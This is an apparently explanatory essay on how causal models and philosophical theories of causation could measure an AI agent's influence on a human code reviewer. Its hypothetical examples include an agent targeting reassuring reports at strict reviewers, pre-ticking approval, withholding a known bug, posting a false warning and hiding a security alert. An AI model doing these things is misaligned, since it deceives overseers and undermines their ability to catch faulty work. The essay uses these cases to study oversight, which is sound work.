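# Causal measures of an AI agent's influence on its overseers

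## What does it mean to ask how far an AI agent influenced its overseer?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions, including the messages it sends, in pursuit of some objective. Its overseers often learn what it has done from the agent itself, as when it writes both the code and the summary of the code. A causal measure of influence is a number meant to represent how much the agent's conduct changed what its overseers believed or decided. The tools for building such a measure come partly from philosophers, who have argued for centuries about what it takes for one event to cause another, and partly from statisticians and computer scientists, who have expressed causal claims in mathematics. It is less clear whether those tools give one definite number for an agent and its overseer, as even a small example shows.

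A coding agent has finished a change to a company's software, and a human reviewer has to decide whether it goes live. The agent can send no report, a plain report listing what it altered, or a reassuring report that adds a claim that everything is thoroughly checked and safe. The reviewer reads the report R, if there is one, forms a credence B (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that the change is safe, and makes a choice C to approve or reject it. Suppose the company randomly chooses which report, if any, the reviewer sees in each of many reviews, and counts the approvals.

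| Report (R) | Share of changes approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Plain | 0.5 |
| Reassuring | 0.8 |

The numbers in this approval case are invented. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent sent a reassuring report and the reviewer approved. How much of the approval was due to the agent? One natural answer is 0.3, the gap between a reassuring report and a plain one. Another is 0.4, the gap between a reassuring report and no report. If Tuesday's reviewer approves everything, the answer seems to be zero. Each figure correctly answers a different question, so most of the work is deciding which question to ask.

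### Overseers and independence

An overseer here is any person or system that reviews an agent's work and can approve, reject or correct it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a fuller definition of human oversight, in which an organisation deliberately assigns people to monitor a system's operation and output and to intervene when something looks risky. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm from the system.

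Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define overseers more narrowly. They distinguish a gate, a human whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision, from a switch, a human who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs on its own. They count only the switch as an overseer. The reviewer in the approval case is a gate, since nothing goes live without a sign-off, and would be an overseer in their sense only by also watching the agent from outside that role. They have good reason to separate the two, since a person who clicks "approve" on everything is formally part of every decision but oversees nothing. The distinction matters less for measuring influence, because an agent can sway a gatekeeper's approval as well as a monitor's decision not to intervene.

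Baum and Laux also hold that effective oversight requires an overseer whose capacity for assessment is at least partly independent of the system. In the approval case, if the agent attaches a reassuring report to every change, safe or unsafe, and the reviewer's credence depends only on the report, the reviewer might approve 80% of the safe changes and 80% of the unsafe ones. The company would then learn nothing about safety from an approval. A reviewer who also read the code might approve 95% of the safe changes and 30% of the unsafe ones, so an approval would be evidence of safety. Dependence can also develop gradually. Baum and Laux describe a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care, where the system's predictions have slowly reshaped the clinician's sense of what a patient in danger looks like. The clinician can still override an alert, but does so with a judgement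 that the system helped to form.

The EU's AI Act addresses the same worry. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and to disregard, override or reverse that output. The article includes no standard for judging how much reliance is too much. An annotated copy of *Article 14* lists the starting dates as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

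Influence is not bad in itself. A truthful warning about a bug ought to change the reviewer's mind, and a reviewer who was unmoved by it would be a worse overseer. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which applies causal models to AI safety, treat influence as a causal concept that other concepts build on. In their view, manipulation and deception concern how someone's beliefs or actions came to be influenced, and usually involve intent as well. A measure of influence would therefore show how much the agent contributed, but not whether it did so honestly.

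### Beliefs and choices

A report can act on the reviewer's credence and on the reviewer's choice, and an agent can move either without the other.

Suppose a reviewer approves anything she thinks is at least 40% likely to be safe. After a plain report from the agent, she would put that likelihood at 50%. The agent's reassuring report raises it to 80%, which changes her belief considerably, but she would have approved either way.

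Now suppose a reviewer wants a credence of at least 0.6 that a change is safe before he approves it, and a plain report leaves him at 0.5. The agent tells him nothing more about safety, but it files the change so that the review tool opens with "approve" already ticked. At the end of a long day, he leaves it ticked. His credence is still 0.5, so the agent has changed his choice without changing his belief.

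Which kind of influence matters depends on what the measure is for. A company that wants to know who is answerable for a faulty release needs to measure the agent's influence on the overseer's choice. If the company is worried about future reviews, it should also measure influence on the overseer's beliefs, because a shift in belief that didn't affect one decision may change a later, closer one. A single figure combining the two would be hard to use for either purpose.

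### One approval, or approvals in general

The question of how far an approval was the agent's doing is ambiguous in a second way, because it can be about token causation or type-level causation. Token causation, which philosophers also call actual causation, holds between particular events, as when one report causes one approval. Type-level causation holds between kinds of event, as when reassuring reports raise approval rates or smoking causes cancer. The table supports the type-level claim about reassuring reports, but it doesn't show whether Tuesday's report caused Tuesday's approval, since Tuesday's reviewer may approve everything. An agent can also cause many individual approvals and rejections without changing the approval rate. This would happen if reassurance won over some reviewers and put off an equal number of suspicious ones.

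The simplest account of token causation is but-for dependence, on which the report caused the approval if the approval would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts that Hume stated a version of this idea in 1748 and that the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory on it in 1973. The simple version can give the wrong answer in cases of preemption, where one cause forestalls a backup that would have produced the same effect, and overdetermination, where two causes are each enough alone. Even where it gives the right answer, applying it requires working out what would have happened without the report. For several decades philosophers mostly analysed token claims with counterfactuals and type-level claims with conditional probabilities. According to the encyclopedia, one framework now dominates the discussion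 of both, and it includes a method for calculating what would have happened.

### A model of the reviewer

The framework is the structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write such a model as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is the set of background variables, which factors outside the model determine, and V is the set of variables the model is about. F contains one function for each variable in V, and P(U) is a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness in the model comes from U, so once the background variables have definite values, the functions determine everything else.

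For the approval case the important background factor is the reviewer's bar T, the lowest credence at which that reviewer, on that day, approves a change. Let the bars spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model then has three lines:

- R ← whichever report the agent's policy selects (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes)
- B ← 0.4 if R is none, 0.5 if R is plain, 0.8 if R is reassuring
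- C ← approve if B ≥ T, otherwise reject

If the bars are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a credence of 0.8 exceeds 80% of them, so the model reproduces the table. The credences equal the approval rates only because the bars are evenly spread, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the model, that means replacing the first line with "R ← plain" and keeping the lines for B and C. The usual notation is do(R = plain). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process (one that comes from outside the system) with no essential connection to human action. For example, a faulty mail filter that removed the reassuring sentences from reports at random would count as an intervention.

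### Seeing, setting and looking back

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these models, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what to expect after observing something, intervention concerns what would happen if one set a variable to a chosen value, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this same case if something had been different. In the approval case, the three questions have different numerical answers, one of which has the wrong sign.

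We start with association. Suppose the company never ran its lottery and has only its logs, in which the agent chose which report to send. Half the reviewers are lenient, with bars below 0.5, and half are strict, with bars above it. The agent has learned which reviewers are strict and sends reassuring reports mostly to them. In 1,000 logged reviews, it sent reassuring reports to 400 of the 500 strict reviewers and 100 of the 500 lenient ones, and plain reports to the rest. Of the 500 reviewers who got reassuring reports, 340 approved: all 100 lenient ones and the 240 strict ones with bars between 0.5 and 0.8. Of the 500 who got plain reports, all 400 lenient reviewers approved and all 100 strict ones refused.

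| | Approved after reassuring report | Approved after plain report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, agent chooses the report | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Lottery chooses the report | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

Reassurance raises approvals by 30 percentage points, but an analyst with only the logs would conclude that it lowers them, because the agent aimed it at the people who were hardest to convince. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example of the same reversal. In their model, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, because physicians gave it mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. More data of the same kind would not correct the error in either case. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, review the field and state that causal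 inference needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. In the approval case, the lottery makes one such assumption safe, namely that the choice of report is unrelated to the reviewer's bar.

Assigning reports by lottery still does not show whether the reassuring report changed Tuesday's decision. The reviewer read that report and approved the change. To know whether the report made the difference, we need to know whether the same reviewer would have rejected the change after reading a plain report. Pearl's procedure for answering this kind of question has three steps.

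1. Infer the background factors from what happened (abduction). The reviewer approved at a credence of 0.8, so the bar was no higher than 0.8. If the lottery picked the report, the bar is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8.
2. Change the variable (action). Replace the line for R with "R ← plain".
3. Recompute (prediction). The credence becomes 0.5. The reviewer still approves if the bar is at most 0.5, which has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and rejects with probability 0.375.

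So the chance that this approval depended on the reassurance is 0.375. The first step distinguishes this calculation from an ordinary forecast. A forecast for a fresh reviewer who gets a plain report should put the probability of approval at 0.5. We already know that Tuesday's reviewer had a bar of 0.8 or lower, so approval after a plain report is somewhat more likely for them. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars, between predicting a scene from its history and a new action, and using what actually followed to infer which world the car was in.

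The answer also depends on how the report was chosen. Suppose Tuesday's approval came from the logs instead, where the agent targets strict reviewers. Of the 340 approvals after a reassuring report, 240 came from strict reviewers, all of whom would have refused after a plain report. The probability that the approval depended on the reassurance is now 240/340, or about 0.71. The report, the credence and the decision are the same as before, but the probability has changed because the agent's choice to send reassurance is evidence that it was facing a strict reviewer.

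The difference between 0.375 and 0.71 could decide a lawsuit. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on a UCLA website, describes the civil-court standard, under which a defendant's action counts as the cause of an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without it. If the injury is a harmful approval, the agent's reassurance meets that standard using the 0.71 from the logs, but not using the 0.375 from the lottery.

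Both figures depend on the model. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) identifies inferring the background factors as the computationally hardest step, because it requires working backwards through the functions from outcomes to what produced them. It also points to an underlying assumption that the background in the altered model corresponds to the background in the original. Here, that means assuming the reviewer's bar would have been the same if the report had been plain. If a plain report would have made the reviewer warier and raised the bar, 0.375 is too low. We can't check this, because nobody can rerun Tuesday morning with the same reviewer and a different report. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost always underdetermine the answers at the levels above. The approval table is compatible with mechanisms other than evenly spread bars,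 and those can give different answers about Tuesday.

### Four tests for a measure

The approval case has so far produced 0.3, 0.4, −0.12, 0.375 and 0.71, and each is in some sense the agent's influence. Anyone proposing a measure of influence would have to explain which of these values it should give, and why. Four tests seem reasonable for such a measure.

1. Its variables are fixed. Suppose an analyst records only whether the agent sent a report, without distinguishing plain from reassuring. The effect of "a report" is then 0.1 if the reports are all plain, 0.4 if they are all reassuring, and 0.25 for an even mix, so setting this variable has no definite effect until someone specifies the mix. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl accept something similar for token causation. In *Causes and Explanations* they note that two closely related models can disagree about whether one event caused another,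 and that the modeller has to decide which variables to include. They regard this as a virtue, because it moves the argument to the question of which model represents the world better. That is reasonable so long as the argument can be won. What makes a model apt for a given situation is itself a matter of debate, and McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, devotes a paper to it.

2. Its baseline is fixed. The baseline is the alternative with which the agent's actual behaviour is compared, and moving it from a plain report to no report turns 0.3 into 0.4. A measure has to name its baseline and have some reason for it.

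3. Its value survives harmless redescription. A redescription is harmless if it changes the labels and leaves every reviewer's response as it was. Consider a measure that compares the reassuring report with the average of the alternatives. With "none" and "plain" as the alternatives, it gives 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. Now split "none" into "no message" and "an empty message", both with an approval rate of 0.4. The average drops to 0.433 and the measured influence rises to 0.367, although nothing about the agent or the reviewers has changed. Written reports raise the problem constantly, because there are endless ways to word the same reassurance. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way round it. Counterfactuals worked out over the individual pieces of text that a language model emits take no account of meaning, so the method reasons about an abstraction of the text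 and only afterwards maps the result back to wording.

4. Some obtainable data would determine it. Data alone never suffice, since all causal and counterfactual claims are conditional on assumptions, a point that Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasises. So the test is whether the quantity is identifiable, meaning that the available data together with the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine with exactly this job: a query, a model and some datasets go in, and out comes a verdict on whether the query is computable from them. The assumptions need to be ones that people have grounds to believe, or the test is too easy to pass.

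The requirement about data is a practical one. A company deciding whether to discount last month's approvals needs a figure that somebody can estimate. If two analysts disagree about the figure and no data they could collect would settle it, the company is not much better off than if the figure did not exist. This holds even if, as seems right, a quantity can have a definite value that nobody can find out.

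## Did the overseer decide this way because of the agent's message?

To apply the but-for test, we have to judge what would have happened without the agent's message, so we need an account of what makes such a judgment true. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) gave one using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more like ours than any world with A but not C.

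To judge what would have followed from a plain report on Tuesday, we look for the most similar world in which the agent sent one. Lewis thinks that world's history matches ours exactly until just before the report. A small violation of the laws of nature then makes the agent send the plain report, and events follow those laws from then on. He doesn't say exactly how to weigh one kind of similarity against another, and he accepts that this makes causal claims somewhat vague.

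If Tuesday's report had been plain, it would still have reached the same reviewer, because the comparison keeps history fixed. Someone might argue otherwise, since the company's logs show that the agent aimed its reassurance at strict reviewers. On that argument, a plain report would mean that the reviewer was lenient and would have approved anyway. Lewis rejects this kind of backward reasoning from an event to its causes. He points out that if a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong.

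Lewis then distinguishes causal dependence from causation. Causal dependence between two distinct events that both occurred is but-for dependence. An event C causes an event E if a chain of these dependences links C to E, even if E doesn't depend directly on C. Suppose Tuesday's reviewer has an approval threshold of 0.6 and the same credences as before. She approves the change at 0.8 after the reassuring report and would have rejected it at 0.4 without the report, so the report caused the approval. Small changes to the case make it much less straightforward to say whether the report was a cause.

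### Backups, duplicates and silence

Suppose the review tool sends an automatic test summary whenever the agent has filed nothing by nine o'clock, and the summary would have raised the reviewer's credence to 0.7. On Tuesday the agent files its reassuring report at ten to nine, so the tool sends nothing, and the reviewer reads the report and approves. If the agent had filed nothing, she would have read the summary and approved anyway. This is a case of preemption. Under the but-for test, the report did not cause the approval, even though it was the only thing she read.

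Lewis's chains of dependence solve this problem. The overseer's reading of the report depends on the agent having sent it, and her approval depends on her reading it. If she had somehow skipped the report, the tool would still have sent nothing, and she would have rejected the change at 0.4. No such chain starts from the test summary, so the 1973 theory correctly counts the report as a cause and the summary as not a cause. However, the report's presence made no difference to the decision, and the theory has no way to convert the chain into an amount of influence.

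The chain also breaks if the backup is already in place. Suppose both documents are in the review tool from the start, in separate tabs. The reviewer reads the agent's report first and opens the test summary only if she is still below 0.6. On Tuesday she approves straight after the report. If any step between the report and the approval had been missing, she would have opened the other tab and approved anyway, so no chain of dependences connects the report to the approval. Philosophers call this late preemption. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's reaches it first.

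The reviewer's decision is overdetermined if a second agent, which scans code for security flaws, also sends a reassuring report and she reads both before deciding. Either report alone would have taken her past 0.6. The but-for test therefore counts neither report as a cause of her approval, although she would have rejected the change without any report. Lewis declined to test his theory on such cases because he had no firm opinion about them. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) added that we might call both events causes or neither, and that we can still call the combination a cause. That works well enough if one agent sent both reports, since a company can treat them as a single message. If two firms supplied the agents, each can truthfully say that removing its own report would not have changed the decision.

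The but-for test counts too many omissions as causes. Suppose the agent discovers a bug that could corrupt customer records and doesn't report it. The tool sends a test summary that doesn't cover the bug, and the reviewer approves with a credence of 0.7. A warning would have lowered her credence to 0.2, so the approval depended on the agent's silence. But it depended in the same way on the silence of everyone else who might have warned her, including an accountant who has never seen the code. In a well-known example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, flowers die because the gardener didn't water them, but they would also have lived if the Queen had watered them.

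Lewis accepts all these absences as causes. He thinks we don't mention most of them because they are irrelevant to the conversation or too obvious. Another option is to require that a cause depart from what is normal or expected, which would single out the agent's failure to report the bug if reporting bugs is part of its job. The causal verdict would then depend partly on what the analyst thinks the agent should have done, so two analysts who disagreed about its duties would also disagree about its influence.

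Replacing certainties with chances isn't enough to get amounts of influence out of this theory, because one event can make another more likely without causing it. Lewis once held that an event depends on another if its chance would have been much lower otherwise. *Causation as Influence* (2004), a longer version of his 2000 paper, explains the problem with an example. Terrorists put unreliable bombs on two flights, one bomb goes off, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb that failed had made that headline more likely, but it didn't cause it. Similarly, an agent might leave two notes for a reviewer who happens to read only one. Both notes made approval more likely beforehand, but only the one she read persuaded her.

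### Chains that reach too far

Lewis defines causation by chains of dependence, which makes it transitive: anything that causes a cause of the approval also causes the approval. Suppose the agent posts a false warning to get another team's safe change rejected. A moderator deletes the warning before the reviewer sees it. The reviewer reads the team's own notes, reaches a credence of 0.7 and approves the change. The deletion depended on the warning, and the approval depended on the deletion, since the reviewer would have rejected the change if she had read the warning. By Lewis's definition, the agent's warning therefore caused the approval.

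The case copies an example of Ned Hall's, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. Lewis is willing to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking, though this seems wrong. He suggests that we confuse what such events generally promote with what they did on this occasion, and he notes that historians trace chains of causes without checking whether the last event would have happened without the first. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, finds the result unacceptable. In his example, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, trips, and arrives too late. His tripping mattered to the breakage, but nobody would explain the breakage by his attempt to prevent it, or blame him for the attempt.

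I think Hall is right, at least where overseers are concerned. An agent shouldn't get credit for an approval because somebody undid its attempt to prevent that approval. But Lewis's answer to preemption fails without transitivity, unless something else replaces it. A measure that compares only the actual decision with the decision without the message also can't distinguish the successful reassurance from the deleted warning, because the reviewer approves either way in both cases.

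### Varying the message

In his later theory, Lewis considers a range of alternatives to the message. This is useful in the preemption case, where "if the agent had not sent the reassuring report" could mean that it sent no report or that it sent a plain one. With no report, the tool sends its summary and the reviewer approves the change. With a plain report, the tool sends nothing, her credence stays at 0.5, and she rejects the change.

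Lewis uses "alteration" to mean a version of an event, or a similar alternative to it, with every detail of its time and manner fixed. C influences E if, across a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C, different alterations of E would have followed. Whether, when and how E occurs then varies with whether, when and how C occurs. Lewis defines causation as a chain of influence, so it remains transitive.

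The table applies this to the reviewer with two tabs. It assumes that the test summary would bring her to 0.7 after a plain report or no report, but would not change her mind about a specific bug.

| Report the agent might have sent | Final credence | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, as actually sent | 0.8 | Approve | 9.05 |
| Reassuring, with a long appendix | 0.8 | Approve | 9.15 |
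| Reassuring, but hedged | 0.65 | Approve | 9.05 |
| Plain | 0.7 | Approve | 9.10 |
| None | 0.7 | Approve | 9.05 |
| Warning of a bug | 0.2 | Reject | 9.10 |

Changing the report changes the overseer's credence, the time of her decision and, in one row, the decision itself. Changing only the contents of the summary has no effect, because she never opens that tab. The report, but not the summary, therefore influences the approval. The 1973 theory failed to produce this result for late preemption.

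The new theory also handles what philosophers call trumping. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the senior officer when orders conflict, and the soldiers advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had stayed silent. But they would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whereas changing the sergeant's order would have had no effect. Suppose the company tells its reviewer to follow the security agent whenever two agents disagree, and both agents recommend approval. We can find out which agent she is following by varying their recommendations one at a time.

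Lewis writes that influence comes in degrees "in a rough and multidimensional way", depending on how many alterations there are, how varied they are, how far they lie from what actually happened, and how much their effects differ. He gives no rule for combining these factors into a single amount. One could average the change in the reviewer's final credence over the five alternatives in the table. The changes are 0, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the average is 0.19. It falls to about 0.09 if we leave out the warning as too unlike the actual report, and to about 0.12 if we keep the warning but add three rewordings of the reassurance that would also have left her at 0.8. This average therefore fails the test of harmless redescription, and Lewis's definition doesn't specify which list of alternatives to use.

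The same gap is a problem for the yes-or-no verdicts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Billy's rock would have changed the shattering if he had thrown it early enough. To deny that his throw influenced the bottle, Lewis needs a measure of distance that counts this alteration as too distant. In the approval case, the reviewer would have rejected the change if the test summary had appeared before the report and listed a failed test. I don't see how to decide whether that is a more distant possibility than the agent sending a warning, the opposite of what it actually told her, without a scale that the theory lacks. Williamson (2020), in *Fragility, Influence and Intrinsicality*, argues that influence is too imprecise to serve as an analysis of causation, and that the two are distinct anyway.

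Critics also complain that the theory admits too many causes. A large dinner may slow down a poison and change the time and manner of the victim's death, but most people wouldn't call the dinner a cause of death. Similarly, a colleague who stops the reviewer for a chat and delays her approval by ten minutes has influenced when it happened. Lewis replies that we can ignore negligible differences, and that what matters is often that one event makes much more of a difference than another. This reply helps with tiny effects, but less with the chat, which delays the approval as much as the long appendix does. We could ignore timing and consider only whether she approves or rejects. Only the last row of the table would then count toward the agent's influence on her choice.

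The theory can also miss a cause. Hall credits Stephen Yablo with an example in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock", programmed to make the bottle shatter in exactly the way and at exactly the moment that it does. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her throw caused the shattering, but no change to it, or to any later point in her rock's flight, would have changed how or when the bottle shattered. The equivalent for an overseer would be a second agent that watches the review, ready to correct any weakness in the first agent's argument at once. *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) argues against the theory with related cases, named after Harry Frankfurt's story of a neuroscientist who would have controlled a man's brain if he hadn't been about to do what she wanted. Lewis had discussed that story and thought a chain through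 the man's later brain states could handle it, but there is no such chain when a backup is ready to intervene at every step, as the Smart Rock is.

### Causes that produce their effects

Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations, counterfactual dependence and production. In production, one event helps to bring about another through a connecting process. Production is transitive and runs through a continuous series of intermediate events. Whether a process is productive depends on the laws of nature and the character of the process itself, so the presence of a backup cause makes no difference.

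Hall makes this precise using sufficiency. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the later event would still have followed had nothing else been happening at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller selection of those events would have been enough. In simple surroundings, each moment has exactly one minimally sufficient set, and if the sets at different times fit together, their members are the producers. Where a backup prevents this, Hall looks for a matching process in simpler surroundings under the same laws. In the two-tab case, we imagine the review without the test summary. The agent's report, her reading of it and her change of mind lead to the approval there, so they also produce it when the summary is in the other tab. Deleting the false warning no longer counts as a cause, because removing a threat to an approval doesn't help to produce it.

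This view has more trouble with withheld information. An omission isn't an event, and Hall argues that it can't produce anything. When the agent keeps quiet about the bug, the test summary helps to produce the approval, but the agent's silence doesn't. Some actions are treated the same way. Suppose a security scanner has flagged the change, and the agent marks the alert as resolved before the reviewer sees it. She would otherwise have rejected the change. But the agent only prevented something that would have prevented the approval, which Hall calls double prevention. In his example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would have attacked a bomber hundreds of miles away. The bombing depends on the shot, though no process connects them. A measure based on production alone would give an agent a score of zero for hiding every alert that its overseer needed to see.

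Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, would divide these cases differently. He counts interrupting a prevention already under way as causation, but not blocking one before it begins. On that view, an agent helps to cause the release of a change if it lifts a hold the scanner has already placed on it, but not if it deletes an alert before the alert has any effect. The distinction may be real, but the company has the same bad release in both cases.

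Hall keeps dependence as a kind of causation partly because of cases like these, and others agree that one relation is not enough. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that philosophers should try to capture the many ways events are bound together rather than a single causal relation. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main accounts provides a complete reductive analysis, though some help separate useful concepts of cause.

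Hall thinks dependence is what matters when choosing what to do. A player who cares only about her team winning shouldn't insist on playing if the team will certainly win with her on the bench, even though she could help produce the victory only by playing. Similarly, a company that wants fewer bad approvals should ask what those approvals depend on, regardless of whether the agent wrote a report, kept quiet or hid an alert. Production matters to the company's choice only if it cares how an approval comes about, for example because it has a rule against agents arguing for their own changes.

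## Do structural causal models settle the hard cases?

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea that outcomes depend on their causes but change the test for dependence. Under their definition, a report can cause an approval that would have happened anyway, as long as the approval depends on the report once we hold certain other facts fixed. They proposed the definition in 2001 and tightened it in 2005, in *Causes and Explanations*. Halpern modified it again in 2015. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call it perhaps the most prominent current definition of actual causation. It has a clear advantage over Lewis's theories because two people who agree on the model can work out the verdict and check each other's answer.

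### Three conditions

Take a structural causal model with definite values for its background variables. Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values, and φ for the outcome, which here is the approval. The expression [X ← x′]φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set X to x′, and ¬φ means that φ does not hold. In the modified version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

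- AC1: X = x and φ are both actually true.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w*, and an alternative x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller selection of its variables satisfies AC2.

AC1 rules out events that never happened. AC3 removes irrelevant factors from a cause, since otherwise the report together with the weather would count as one. AC2 tests whether the approval depends on the report. We change the report, hold the variables in W at their actual values, and check whether the approval fails. If W is empty, this is the but-for test.

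The two-tab review shows what W is for. Let O record whether the reviewer opens the test summary, which she does only if the report leaves her below 0.6. The model is then:

- O ← opened if R is none or plain, unopened if R is reassuring
- B ← 0.8 if R is reassuring; otherwise 0.7 if O is opened; otherwise 0.5 for a plain report and 0.4 for none
- C ← approve if B ≥ 0.6, otherwise reject

The report fails the but-for test, because without it she would have opened the summary and approved anyway. But if we put O in W and hold it at its actual value, "unopened", setting R to none leaves her at 0.4, and she rejects the change. That satisfies AC2, so the report caused the approval.

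The summary, which the overseer never opened, did not cause the outcome. The summary would make a difference if there were no report, but AC2 lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values, so we can't hold the report at "none". Halpern and Pearl's definition likewise counts Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of the bottle shattering, once we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

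The reviewer in this comparison behaves strangely, because they have no report and still don't open the only other document. Halpern and Pass admit that holding variables fixed can look ad hoc, and they defend it with an example about lending. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through their salary and through the lender's prejudices about who repays. We might think it acceptable for the lender to consider salary but not to act on prejudice. To study the effect through salary alone, we hold the lender's view of the applicant's reliability fixed. Holding O fixed similarly separates the effect of what the report said from its effect on whether the reviewer opened the other tab. That is a good causal question, but the answer doesn't tell the company how to prevent bad approvals.

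AC2 also requires only one alternative that would have led to rejection, so the verdict depends on which values R can take. Suppose R can also be "warning of a bug", and she would reject the change after a warning whatever the summary contained. The report is then a but-for cause, without holding anything fixed. An agent that writes free text could almost always have written something alarming enough to get its own work rejected, so nearly everything it sends would count as a cause of the approvals that follow.

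Halpern and Pass illustrate the problem with a man who runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by typing in a secret 100-digit code. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away caused the explosion, because he could have typed the right code, even if he didn't know it. To apply the definition usefully to an AI agent, somebody first has to decide which reports the agent could realistically have sent.

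### Two reports, each enough alone

In the overdetermined case, the coding agent and the security agent both send reassuring reports, R1 and R2. Neither report satisfies the modified AC2 by itself. If we remove R1, we can only leave R2 alone or hold it at its actual value, and the overseer approves either way. If we remove both reports, she rejects, so the pair satisfies AC2. The pair is also minimal, because neither report is enough alone, and the modified definition therefore counts it as the cause of the approval.

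Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gets the same result for two snipers whose bullets hit a victim at exactly the same moment. He notes that Halpern repeatedly suggests also counting each member of a joint cause as a cause, and by that rule each sniper caused the death.

The original version reaches that answer directly. Its AC2 has two parts:

- (a) There is a set W of other variables, a setting w of those variables, actual or not, and an alternative x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
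- (b) With X at its actual value x and W at w, φ still holds, and it holds even if we fix any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

The words "actual or not" let us set R2 to none, even though the security agent did send a report. The reviewer then approves with R1 and rejects without it, so R1 is a cause. By the same reasoning, R2 is also a cause. If two firms supplied the agents, neither could excuse itself under either version by saying that its own report made no difference, but the original version gives this result without treating the reports as a pair.

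But the freedom to imagine things that didn't happen creates false causes in other cases. Suppose the coding agent writes a reassuring draft that will reach the reviewer only if a manager forwards it, and the manager doesn't. The security agent sends its own reassuring report, and the reviewer approves. The unread draft should not count as a cause of the approval. Yet under the original AC2, we can imagine that the manager forwarded the draft and the security agent stayed silent, and in that situation the approval depends on the draft.

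The approval case follows one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Under their 2005 definition, A's loading the gun is not a cause of the death, because the outcome must still occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. In the approval case, if the security agent is silent and the manager still hasn't forwarded the draft, the reviewer rejects the change, so the draft is not a cause. The modified definition rules out the draft more simply, because the variables in W must keep their actual values.

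Beckers shows that a small change brings the problem back. Suppose the security agent sends its report only when the manager forwards nothing. If there had been no draft and the manager had forwarded the agent's empty file, the security agent would have stayed silent and the reviewer would have rejected the change. Neither difference alone would have led to a rejection. On the modified version, the draft is therefore part of a joint cause, together with the manager's inaction. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, and it's hard to disagree, because the draft sat unread in both cases and only the security agent's rule for sending its report changed.

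For judging responsibility, Beckers prefers a definition based on sufficiency. An event is a direct cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of actual events that guarantees the outcome whatever else happens, but would not guarantee it without that event. Beckers links these direct causes into paths. He then adds the counterfactual condition that some alternative to the event would not cause the outcome along the same path or any part of it. Each of the two reports is enough by itself, so each counts as a cause. The unread draft doesn't count, because any set of actual events that guarantees the approval would still guarantee it without the draft.

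### Simplifying the model

Most definitions handle preemption with some technical way to ignore the backup. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) first asks why anyone should care whether an outcome depends on a cause when we ignore part of what we know. He answers that causal claims help people learn and communicate causal models. Someone unsure that their model is right should also consider simpler models with fewer arrows, which allow more possible outcomes. A claim of actual causation means that the outcome depends on the event in at least one of these models.

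The simpler models need equations that don't always return a single value. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024) introduces these with the example of a patient who goes untreated and doesn't recover. A nondeterministic model can leave open whether the treatment would have worked, whereas a deterministic model has to contain some hidden fact that settles it. In the approval case, we therefore needn't assume a hidden fact about whether Tuesday's reviewer would have rejected the change after a plain report.

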